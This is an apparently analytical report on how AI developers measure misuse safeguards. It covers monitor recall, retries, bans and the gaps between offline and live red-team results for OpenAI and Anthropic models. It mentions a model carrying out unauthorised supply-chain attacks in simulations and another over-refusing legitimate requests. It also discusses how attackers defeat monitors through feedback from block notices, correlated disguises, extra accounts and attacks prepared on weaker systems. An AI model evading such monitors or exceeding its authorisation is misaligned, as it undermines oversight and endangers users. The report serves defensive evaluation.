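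The time each attempt takes matters too. The o3 and o4-mini campaign produced about one flagged conversation for every three hours of red-teaming. At that pace, 54 flagged conversations would take about 175 hours, or more than four working weeks. This fits OpenAI's estimate of weeks or months, but it may overstate the time needed, because red-teamers spend much of their time looking for an approach that works, and someone who has found one can probably repeat it in minutes.

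### What a user learns from a block

None of these models includes learning, which is the subject of OpenAI's caveat about adaptive attackers. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1.3% per attempt, and the user learns enough from each block to raise it by a fifth. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 29%, compared with 12% without learning, and it passes 50% at attempt 14 instead of attempt 54.

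The rate of learning is invented, but it shows why the simple model's figures are not an upper limit. Some requests never get past the monitor, but that doesn't help much, because a user who learns which ones fail can stop sending them.

A blocked user learns that the system flagged something, and a clear notice also identifies what it flagged. This helps honest users reword the question, appeal or look elsewhere. They are probably also the great majority of those who see these notices, since most blocks are false alarms when unsafe requests are rare. A vague notice gives an attacker less information, but it leaves an honest user, such as a biologist, unsure whether she broke a rule, phrased something badly or hit a technical fault.

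OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) outlines the company's safeguards but withholds details that could help people get around them. For Astra, OpenAI warns that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. One check monitors for unauthorised actions by the model. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the model continues. In the API, the interface for other companies' software, the task stops. Explaining the problem to the user makes sense when the model's actions triggered the check, but when the user's own behaviour did, the same explanation could help a malicious user get around it.

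Some evidence suggests that feedback helps attackers, but no one has measured well how much. Sharma and colleagues consider the feedback Anthropic gave its bug-bounty participants conservative, because ordinary users usually can't judge whether a technical answer is right. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, access to its monitors' reasoning and the text of its policies. OpenAI says this made weaknesses easier to find than they would be for malicious users. Neither company compared attackers who had this information with similar attackers who did not. A developer could make such a comparison by randomly assigning red-teamers to see either clear or vague block notices and counting the attempts each group needed to succeed.

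A block can also come after the user has seen part of the answer. Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and cut each one off at the point, if any, where the output classifier would have blocked it. The part the user would already have seen was harmful in only 117 cases (1.17%), but a user who keeps trying can collect such fragments.

### After the first success

Once an attempt has worked, *q* no longer applies to the next one. The user can repeat the method until the developer discovers and blocks it, and can share it with others. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) notes that the people who discover and share jailbreaks need not intend any harm. A novice with bad intentions might therefore succeed on the first attempt by using someone else's jailbreak.

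How much damage this does depends on how quickly the developer responds. Clymer and colleagues simulated a service in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With the settings they invented for the example, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, because novices need time to use what they learn. A developer who fixed the problem within one month would have acted in time. But Clymer and colleagues say one month would be too slow if someone could cause large-scale harm within days.

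### Adding bans

A developer can also stop retries by banning the user. Let *b* be the probability that a block leads to a ban. Each attempt then has three possible results: it succeeds, the monitor blocks it and the user loses the account, or the monitor blocks it and the user can try again. The chance of success before a ban is

*q* / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*]

With *q* at 4/309, this comes to about 57% if *b* is 0.01, 12% if *b* is 0.1, and 2.6% if *b* is 0.5. Without bans, a user in the simple model who never gave up would eventually succeed. Even a small chance of a ban therefore greatly reduces the user's chance of success, at least while the user has only one account.

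Some developers may prefer a fixed number of warnings. Clymer and colleagues describe a policy that temporarily suspends a user after repeated suspicious requests, then gives a warning, then bans the account. In the worst cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. A developer who banned users at their tenth block would give them about a 12% chance of succeeding before the ban, about the same as with a *b* of 0.1. Banning them at the third block would cut this to 3.8%.

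The risk of banning honest users limits how strict a developer can be. If a monitor wrongly blocks 10,000 conversations a day and one block in ten leads to a ban (*b* = 0.1), about 1,000 innocent people lose their accounts every day. That rate is acceptable only if a later review separates malicious users from the rest. The developer wants *b* to be high for attackers and close to zero for everyone else.

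OpenAI says that a block for suspicious biology content triggers an automated review, with human reviewers where needed, and that misuse can lead to suspension or, in egregious cases, a report to the police. During the red-teaming of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tested this process by sending two days of red-team traffic through it. Every active red-teamer ended up in the queue for high-risk accounts, and staff then reviewed and banned them all.

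This is encouraging, but it leaves *b* very uncertain. If a red-teamer triggered 50 blocks in two days, even a *b* of 0.1 would lead to a ban more than 99% of the time. OpenAI does not report how many attempts the red-teamers made before their bans, how long the review took, or whether any of them got a dangerous answer first. Red-team traffic also contains few ordinary users, so the test provides little information about wrongful bans. The red-teamers' task was to attack the model, and they had no obvious reason to protect their accounts.

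### Slow reviews and new accounts

The ban formula assumes that a ban takes effect at once, but a human review takes time. If a user can make another 20 attempts between the block that leads to a ban and the ban itself, the chance of success with *b* at 0.1 rises from 12% to 32%. Raising *b* to 0.5 would lower it only to 25%, so this developer would gain more from faster reviews than from stricter ones. The developer could also suspend accounts during review, though this would inconvenience every honest user under review.

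A late ban can still prevent harm. OpenAI claims that its enforcement can detect and respond to dangerous help before the misuse leads to severe harm, even if the monitor has missed an answer. If a weapon takes months to make, banning someone a day after they get their first dangerous answer may well be soon enough. The formula gives the chance of one such answer, which may pose little danger by itself.

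New accounts are a bigger problem. If *b* is 0.1 and the user can open five accounts, one after another, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 12% to about 46%. This assumes that each account starts with a clean record and that the user learns nothing from losing the earlier ones. OpenAI lists multiple accounts and returning banned users among the weaknesses it expects attackers to exploit. It says it has measures against both, but does not say how often they work.

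Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to measure how well bans work. In the main red-team test, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their recorded time. It doesn't ban them, because people who keep losing their accounts spend less time attacking and the results become more erratic. A second team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts despite identity checks. Experts then adjust the penalty for illegal methods that the team can't use.

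If an attempt takes *t* hours and replacing a banned account takes *c* hours, the average time to the first success is

*t*/*q* + (1/*q* − 1) × *b* × *c*

If each attempt takes one hour, *q* is 4/309, and *b* is 0.1, the user needs about 77 hours for the attempts and goes through between seven and eight accounts. If a new account takes five hours to arrange, the total is about 115 hours. If strict identity checks raise the time per account to 40 hours, the total is about 382 hours, even though the monitor and its recall are unchanged.

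### Stricter treatment without a ban

With Astra, OpenAI has introduced a step between a block and a ban. OpenAI explains in its safety overview of the model that it trained Astra to refuse a wider range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts OpenAI rates as higher risk. For these accounts, OpenAI also gives the monitors that issue blocks more context, so that they can detect misuse spread over several conversations.

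In the retry model, this lowers *q* after suspicious behaviour, which counteracts whatever the user learns. Suppose the first block puts an account in the higher-risk group, and *q* drops from 1.3% to 0.3%. The chance of success within 100 attempts then falls from 73% to 27%, without any ban. A security researcher who triggered a false alarm would get less help but keep her account, which is less unfair than losing it.

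OpenAI has not published how many accounts it treats this way, how long the rating lasts, or how often it is wrong. The rating applies to an account, so a banned or restricted user who opens a new one may return to the higher *q* unless OpenAI recognises the person.

A test on separate stored conversations would miss all of this. To include it, the developer would have to replay each red-teamer's conversations in their original order and update the account's rating along the way. Even then, the replay could not show how the red-teamer would have reacted.

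### Tasks that need many answers

One answer is seldom enough to build a weapon, so a single miss is less serious than it looks in the retry model. The many-step model from Sharma and colleagues also includes mistakes in carrying out the answers. In this model, a person completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer, 50% with half the detail, and 5% with less. A user of a helpful-only model always gets full detail. Someone facing Anthropic's classifiers gets full detail at only 60% of steps and half the detail at the rest, and so has a 77% chance of completing each step.

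The gap between 95% and 77% compounds with each step. Over 50 steps, the user of the helpful-only model has a 7.7% chance of completing the project, while the user facing the classifiers has about two chances in a million. The classifiers therefore reduce success about 36,000-fold, which roughly agrees with the five orders of magnitude that Sharma and colleagues report. They present their mathematical model as an illustration rather than an estimate.

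The paper acknowledges that its calculation leaves out retries, although people can probably recover from some errors by asking again. If the user can repeat each failed step once, with an independent result, the chance of completing all 50 steps with the classifiers in place rises from two in a million to 6.6%. Retries also help the user of the helpful-only model, whose chance of success rises to 88%. The classifiers then reduce success by a factor of about 13 instead of 36,000. If each step allows two retries, the factor is less than 2.

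These figures probably overstate what retries can do. To retry, a person has to notice that a step has failed, and a non-expert may notice only after weeks of laboratory work, if at all. Materials and time also run out. Still, the large reduction depends on treating every error as final, which is least realistic for the patient attacker in OpenAI's threat model.

The effort required also depends heavily on whether a miss can be reused. Suppose someone needs 50 dangerous answers and *q* is 4/309. If each answer requires a new miss, the project takes about 3,900 attempts on average, and with *b* at 0.1 the user loses about 380 accounts. If the first miss reveals a method that works for the other 49 answers, the project takes about 126 attempts and the user loses about eight accounts. This is a good reason for OpenAI to concentrate on preventing universal jailbreaks, as it says it has done.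 The 98.7% would be the same in either case, because OpenAI's test did not check whether anyone could reuse the four misses.

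## What live tests found in systems that had offline scores

Live testers usually report how many universal jailbreaks they found and how long that took, so their results can't be converted into a recall figure. But when a developer publishes both live results and offline scores for the same system, or for closely related ones, we can check whether systems with good offline scores were also hard to break.

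Researchers have repeatedly found that defences with strong scores on a fixed set of attacks often fail once attackers can adapt to them. The results from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly fit this pattern, but only loosely, because the offline and live tests nearly always differ in other ways too, such as the version of the safeguards, what the attackers could see, or what they were trying to get.

### Seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent

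The monitor for ChatGPT agent had an offline recall of 83.8% on hard, expert-labelled cases. Its best-informed live attackers came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to OpenAI, AISI attacked the safeguards over four rounds while OpenAI patched them. AISI found seven universal attacks, and all seven also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent.

AISI had started testing o3 with an earlier set of safeguards in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a month after OpenAI published the 98.7% figure. This may be the closest thing to a live test of the o3 monitor, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the earlier safeguards included that monitor, or how many of the seven attacks date from this stage. If the monitor was included, then it failed against reusable attacks within months of catching 98.7% of stored conversations. The 98.7% figure could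 still be right, because the red-teamers who produced those conversations probably never had to get past the monitor.

Unlike an ordinary attacker, AISI had access to the monitor's reasoning, OpenAI's policy text and helpful-only versions of the models. The helpful-only versions let it attack the monitor without first getting past the main model's refusals. OpenAI also switched off account bans during the testing, so it is hard to say how long an ordinary attacker would have needed.

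By September 2025, AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports on its biological safeguards, including those of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers. Others described configuration faults in the product that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Better recall would not have fixed these faults, because the monitor never flagged anything on those routes. A simulated blocking test can't find them, because the tester gives the monitor every stored conversation and so assumes that the product would have done the same.

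The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried instead to take over the agent. It found two software vulnerabilities that at first looked useless because of the product's other protections, then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. No number of stored conversations about biology would have revealed it.

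FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent over two weeks. OpenAI reports that FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some safeguards but not all. FAR.AI judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure.

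Forty hours without a full bypass is fairly weak evidence. If a team like FAR.AI's finds full bypasses at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of finding none in 40 hours is e^(−40*λ*). This chance falls to 5% when *λ* is about 0.075, so the result is compatible with up to one full bypass every 13 hours on average.

OpenAI's 16 biosafety red-teamers used a pre-release version of the ordinary web interface. They made 179 submissions, 16 of which scored above OpenAI's risk thresholds. That proportion isn't a success rate, because the red-teamers chose what to submit and OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts they made.

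Tests of related versions of one product produced seven universal attacks, three partial ones or up to 16 serious submissions, depending on who attacked. The testers' access and time probably explain more of this variation than any difference between the versions.

### Anthropic's bounty and the 95%

The prototype classifiers largely withstood a live test, Anthropic's bug bounty. From usage logs, Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours attacking them, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail given by a model without safeguards. When the researchers required detail similar to that model's, no participant obtained more than six answers.

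Whether the prototype passed depends on what an attacker could do with six detailed answers about weapons. Someone who needs help with every step of a project may still fail with six answers out of ten, but a trained chemist stuck on one step might need only one.

The bounty tested a different system from the one that produced the offline result of about 95%. Participants attacked prototype classifiers that Anthropic had built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their questions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The prototype was far too strict for a product. The 95% comes from later classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, with new rules that covered only chemical weapons.

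The bounty is therefore good evidence that a very strict system can withstand thousands of hours of red-teaming, and the 95% result is good evidence that a usable system stops most attacks assembled from known parts. Neither result shows whether the usable system would have withstood that much red-teaming.

Cunningham and colleagues reported in 2026 that red-teaming the older two-classifier design turned up about one high-risk vulnerability for every 53,000 queries, so attackers could break it, though not often.

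The same classifiers could produce both this rate and the much higher one from an offline test, in which about one attempt in 20 got through. An offline attempt succeeded if it got a sufficiently detailed answer to one question. A high-risk vulnerability had to work on most of a set of questions, and the great majority of the queries were presumably exploratory or failed steps in developing an attack.

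### Hours to break GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) allows a closer comparison of offline and live results than the earlier cards, because it reports both the whole monitoring system's offline recall and the results of outside attacks on the same release. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable.

The system keeps the two stages used for ChatGPT agent. For Sol and the mid-sized model, Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it generates an answer. If the activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check determines whether to block it.

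The offline test mixed borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. OpenAI gives recall for prompts, for the model's answers, and overall:

| | Prompts | Answers | Overall | Overall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| **Cybersecurity** | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

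The last column is calculated from the first two. For biology it is 1 − 0.123 × 0.103, which matches o3's figure only by coincidence. The calculation assumes that OpenAI checked both the prompt and the answer in each case and counted the case as caught if either check flagged it. That seems likely, because the overall figures are higher than those for either check alone.

On that reading, the prompt check in biology caught about half of the cases the answer check missed. In cybersecurity, it caught only about 4% of the cases the answer check missed, although it caught three quarters of all cybersecurity cases. So a cybersecurity case that got past one check usually got past the other too. This should make universal jailbreaks easier to find, since an attacker may need only one disguise to beat both checks.

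AISI's successful attacks were also in cybersecurity. It found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, without seeming to reduce its performance on public benchmarks. OpenAI reports no AISI result on biology, so outsiders can't tell whether the higher recall there would have slowed AISI down.

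OpenAI had itself searched for such attacks, using over 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours for automated red-teaming. It then tested the best universal jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With an early version of the safeguards blocking, the success rate under the jailbreak was 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it was 0%.

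The early safeguards stopped about 88% of the tasks that the jailbreak could otherwise have completed, but this result is worse than it looks because an attack could run to hundreds of tool calls, giving them many chances to catch it. If a task had only three steps worth flagging, and the safeguards missed each one independently at the 19.4% rate implied by the overall recall for cybersecurity, fewer than 1% of tasks would have got through, instead of 12%. The early safeguards may have had a lower recall, but it would have had to be about 51% to explain the difference. More probably, the misses were strongly correlated, as one would expect when the same disguise works at every step.

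The fall to 0% shows that OpenAI fixed this particular attack. Others could evidently be found with little more searching, because AISI's people were finding them in hours. AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording, and it saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. This may explain much of its speed. OpenAI doesn't say whether its automated search for GPT-5.6 had the same information.

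Four private red-teaming organisations had similar access and attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch, but does not say how many jailbreaks they found. It also worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

AISI also developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the previous release, in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had identified for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

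Some of OpenAI's other measurements improved considerably between the two releases. On cybersecurity requests from real traffic, the main model's own safety score rose from 0.928 for GPT-5.5 to 0.981 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. AISI still needed only hours with GPT-5.6. Because "hours" is imprecise, GPT-5.6 may have taken AISI two or three times as long as GPT-5.5 did, but the published live results show no improvement on the scale of the offline ones.

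### Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on internal and external attacks. In the offline tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks and Sol refused 59%.

This comparison puts Sol at a disadvantage compared with Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the prompts with instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and OpenAI acknowledges that low scores for those models are therefore to be expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training data, which reduces the risk that Astra had simply learned the attacks but doesn't remove Sol's disadvantage.

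The effect is larger still in biology:

| Offline test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe biology requests, main model alone** | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| **Severe biology jailbreaks, main model alone** | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| **Cybersecurity jailbreaks, main model alone** | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| **SecureBio's harmful biology requests, with safeguards** | 66.2% | 82.9% |

Sol gave safe answers to 94% of severe biology requests in one test and 10% in another. Both figures are correct, but OpenAI published only the higher one when it released Sol in July. Someone who relied on that figure could not have known how Sol would do against a capable automated attacker. Astra's 98.2% may depend just as much on the attackers OpenAI had at the time.

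The last row comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that ran its own questions on a version of Astra with safeguards. Although SecureBio counted replies without real substance as refusals, Astra still answered about one in six of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. This is hard to reconcile with the 99.8% unless the two organisations disagree about what should be refused, which they probably do. In its earlier assessment of Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers that got through varied a good deal in risk. Astra's higher refusal rate extended to SecureBio's benign requests, of which it allowed 95.3%, compared with 99% for Sol.

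OpenAI ran another test that falls between offline and live. Automated attackers converse with the model, read its answers and adjust their strategy. If an attacker gets *n* attempts, the model passes only if all *n* fail, so the test directly measures the effect of retries. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI had not used to train it. However, these attackers faced only the main model, so they had no monitor to learn from.

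Four private organisations also tested Astra's safeguards by attacking the complete system, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This is better than any result OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6, but part of the improvement may come from the criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much capability the model kept. For cybersecurity, it used ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit development. OpenAI had used similar benchmarks to rank the attacks on GPT-5.6, but it reported on "all findings" for that model, so an attack that counted as a finding for GPT-5.6 in July might not have been mentioned for Astra in September.

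Astra's testers may also have seen less than those who attacked GPT-5.6, who could read the monitor's chain of thought. For Astra, OpenAI mentions feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards, but not the chain of thought.

OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added mitigations. Its red-teamers could often read the model's reasoning and the internal policies, which the outside testers apparently could not. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the computing done by the attacking models. Because of that omission, the figure doesn't mean that OpenAI searched less than it had for GPT-5.6.

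The AI Security Institute (AISI) had jailbroken GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but OpenAI lists no AISI jailbreak round among its safeguard tests for Astra. In simulations AISI published on 28 September 2026, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. But the testers had deliberately switched off the classifiers, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, so the result shows little about how well the monitor works.

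On 22 September, OpenAI added two cheaper models to the card, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Sol refused 79.8% of the same cybersecurity jailbreaks, and Luna refused 87.5%. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones. Both models run behind the same safeguards as GPT-5.6, so AISI's July results are more relevant to their monitors than the clean result for Astra.

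### How much a live test can miss

AISI tends to describe progress by how long a jailbreak takes. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI had jailbroken every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Time is more useful than a count of jailbreaks because a developer can compare it with the effort a real attacker might make. But seven hours for AISI could be months for someone without its skill and access.

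Adding up many people's hours can be misleading for a related reason. The average would have been about 12 hours per person if all 405 people Anthropic invited had taken part, and 47 hours if only 100 had. An attack that takes one skilled person 200 hours of steady work might not turn up in either case, even though the total ran to thousands of hours. The earlier calculation for FAR.AI has the same weakness, because it assumes that the fortieth hour is no more likely to produce a bypass than the first.

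Payment rules affect what people look for. Anthropic paid by the number of questions answered. In OpenAI's bounty for ChatGPT agent, selected researchers try to climb a "ladder" of several steps with a single jailbreak strategy. Both schemes reward universal jailbreaks, which the developers most want to find, but give people little reason to perfect an attack that works on one important question. Someone who thinks a jailbreak is worth more than $15,000 elsewhere also has little reason to report it.

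Attackers adapt to the grading too, as Anthropic's most successful participants did. The capability check that OpenAI used for Astra is harder to game this way, because a vague answer with the right keywords won't produce a working exploit. But a strict check can miss dangerous attacks, because an attack that makes the model noticeably less capable may not qualify even if the weakened model could still help a novice.

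Patching a system after a successful attack makes the test result harder to use. If testers break a system in six hours and the developer fixes the fault, that time applies only to the unpatched version, and nobody knows how long the next attack will take. When ChatGPT agent launched, OpenAI had patched all seven of AISI's attacks and still planned to share the updated system with AISI for further testing. Readers of the system card could not tell how hard it would be to find another attack.

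OpenAI did more to check its patches for Astra. It retried previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks, along with systematic variations of established attacks, and none produced a successful exploit on the benchmark. This suggests that the fixes also cover close variants of the original attacks. They can't be expected to cover new methods, and OpenAI's own searches found some of these.

A developer could estimate how many attacks remain by letting two teams work separately on a version that it doesn't patch in the meantime. If one team finds *a* attacks, the other finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same, the total number is roughly

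*a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose two teams each find seven jailbreaks. If five are the same, there are about ten in total, and the teams know nine of them. If only one is the same, there are about 49, and 36 would remain after the developer patched the 13 the teams found. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. For jailbreaks it tends to give too low a number, because both teams will find the easy ones. Someone also has to decide when two attacks are the same. Still, the estimate would be more informative than a statement that the developer has fixed everything. Five outside groups, including AISI, attacked GPT-5.6, but OpenAI doesn't report how much their findings overlapped.

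OpenAI responds to doubts about undiscovered attacks by arguing that an attacker has to avoid detection while looking for one. It reports AISI's view that, towards the end of their work in 2025, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. AISI could ignore the flags because OpenAI had disabled bans for it. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. OpenAI also continues to red-team its models after launch and has a team that responds to new jailbreaks.

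The point about flags holds even if many attacks remain undiscovered, but it assumes that the attacker searches for them on the product OpenAI watches most closely. AISI began on o3 with older safeguards, and its seven attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. An attacker could likewise develop a method on an older or less closely monitored system and use only the finished version on the new one, where it might set off few flags or none. OpenAI could test this by running AISI's finished attacks from new accounts, with bans switched on, and counting how many answers each account received before it was banned.

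## Whether a high block rate supports a claim of safety

Someone who reads that a monitor blocked 98.7% of flagged conversations might conclude that the system reliably prevents this kind of misuse. OpenAI did not draw that conclusion about o3 and o4-mini, and its caveat about adaptive attackers warns against it. The conclusion would more or less follow, though, if five premises were true. Each premise turns the figure into a stronger claim:

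1. The labels are right. Then the monitor caught 98.7% of a set of truly unsafe conversations.
2. The simulation matches deployment. Then the running product would have blocked them too.
3. Future attempts resemble the flagged set. Then the product will block about 98.7% of those as well.
4. A block ends the attempt. Then about 98.7% of the people who try will leave without a dangerous answer.
5. The remaining misses do little harm. Then the system prevents the misuse that matters.

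### What would support each premise

A simulated blocking test assumes the labels are right, so it provides no evidence that they are. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight ways of judging harm on identical model outputs. The choice of method and cutoff changed the measured success rate of attacks, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. These experiments used general harmful requests in English and two open models, so they don't show how much expert labels on biology would vary. To check the labels, a developer could ask experts to relabel the conversations without knowing the monitor's verdicts, and publish how often they agreed.

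Sometimes the labels are wrong. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reread ten prompts that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be fine. The earlier study had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category as a weakness of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A test using these prompts would have penalized a monitor for letting the harmless ones through.

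The simulation gives evidence about the monitor's scores, but not about whether the product acts on them. A developer could check this with fairly little effort by running the stored conversations through the live product, with a script in place of the main model that repeats the stored answers. The monitor would read the same text as in the simulation, but the product's own software would have to send the text to the monitor and stop the answer. If the simulation blocked a conversation and the product didn't, the fault would probably be outside the monitor. The check would miss faults on any route into the product that it didn't use.

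It is harder to check whether future attempts resemble the flagged set, because that requires a collection of real attacks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure based on shared vocabulary, the harmful prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. However, those queries came from ordinary use, so the harmful prompts could still resemble real attacks. According to the paper, there is no known large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Developers could keep conversations from accounts they have banned and measure recall on those, although the result would leave out everyone they never caught.

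Without such a link, the test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Suppose half of next year's attackers use a method that appears in none of the 309 conversations, and the monitor misses it every time. Recall in use would be about 49%, even though the test measured 98.7%.

Product logs would provide the best evidence on whether a block ends an attempt. A developer could use them to count how many blocked users ask again within a day and how many eventually get an answer. The simulation provides no evidence on this because it stops at the first block. *GreyZone* (2026) describes two cases in which automated attackers used an application's responses to change their approach. One attacker got confidential information after an initial refusal and the other never did, but two cases are too few to show how often attackers succeed after a refusal.

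The harm from the remaining misses is the easiest to investigate. A biologist could probably read OpenAI's four missed conversations in an afternoon and judge how much each would help someone make a weapon. But this wouldn't show whether an attacker could reuse the method from a missed conversation for more dangerous requests.

A system can also be safe when one of these premises is false. For example, blocked users may keep trying but lose their accounts before they learn anything dangerous. The developer's evidence of safety would then have to include how quickly it bans users, and the 98.7% would be only a small part of that evidence.

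### The case for testing on stored attacks

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with a weapon are probably unskilled, and many presumably give up when the system blocks them. A stored set of attacks by experts may be harder to block than anything these people would try. Blocks also slow down those who keep trying and give the developer a reason to look at their accounts.

A developer can also repeat the test after every change to the monitor, which would be impractical with a thousand hours of red-teaming. Because the conversations stay the same, a sudden drop in recall probably means the latest change broke something.

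There is good evidence that known attacks are worth testing. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports running 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models, using combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. FAR.AI attacked running models rather than replaying stored conversations, but the results show that a company can release a leading model that fails against published techniques.

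FAR.AI calls its accompanying standard "a floor, not a ceiling", and GPT-5.6 illustrates the difference. FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 is the cost of one kind of search, and someone with a better method may need to spend much less. Before the model's launch, AISI had often found universal jailbreaks in it within hours, though with information that ordinary attackers lack. A few hours of an expert's time would normally cost far less than $14,200.

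The more serious objection to the defence is that severe harm may depend on the few people who persist. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a biological weapon, and the main model would answer all of them. Of these, 990 try once and give up, while ten keep trying. If they get an answer, each of the 990 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, and each of the ten has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

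Without a monitor, casual users account for 0.0099 expected disasters and persistent users for 0.01. With a monitor that catches 98.7% of single attempts, only about 13 casual users get an answer, and the expected disasters from casual users fall to 0.00013. If half of the persistent users eventually get through, they account for 0.005.

The monitor has reduced the total risk by about 74%, which is valuable but much less than 98.7%. Five people account for more than 97% of the remaining risk, so perfect recall on single attempts by casual users would hardly reduce it. These numbers are invented, and casual users would matter more if an unskilled person could do serious damage with one answer.

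### Claims the test can support

How strongly a result supports a claim depends on how likely the same result would be if the claim were false. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes this the basis for judging safety tests. If safe and unsafe systems are equally likely to pass a test, passing it is no evidence of safety.

The 98.7% block rate is strong evidence that recall on conversations like these is nearer 99% than 95%. If the conversations are independent, 4 misses in 309 are about 460 times as likely with a true miss rate of 1% as with one of 5%.

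A high score on a stored set may be only weak evidence that a monitor would withstand persistent experts. A monitor that would withstand them might have a 90% chance of scoring above 98%, but one that would not might still have a 70% chance, because the people who produced the set were probably not trying to get past a monitor. Someone who initially gave the claim a 50% probability should then raise it only to 56% after a score above 98%, but reduce it to 25% after a lower score. These percentages are guesses, but they show why a stored set can be better at exposing a bad monitor than at confirming a good one.

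The test can also show whether known attacks are still blocked, which OpenAI checked for Astra by rerunning old jailbreaks. A developer has already had the chance to fix the weaknesses these attacks exploit, so if the classifier misses one, that is a clear warning.

A third use is to compare two monitors, if both are tested on the same conversations at the same false positive rate. Suppose monitor A has a recall of 98.7% and blocks 1% of harmless conversations, while monitor B has a recall of 97% and blocks 0.1%. We can't tell from these figures which is better at detecting danger. The developer should first adjust B's threshold until it also blocks 1% of harmless conversations, or A's until it blocks 0.1%, and then compare recall.

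Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only if the quantities behind them are comparable and the test measures those quantities accurately. They found a study of attacks on a language model that compared rates that weren't comparable. It reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two methods, but the first method had 392 attempts per request and the second had one. If each attempt had a 1% probability of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

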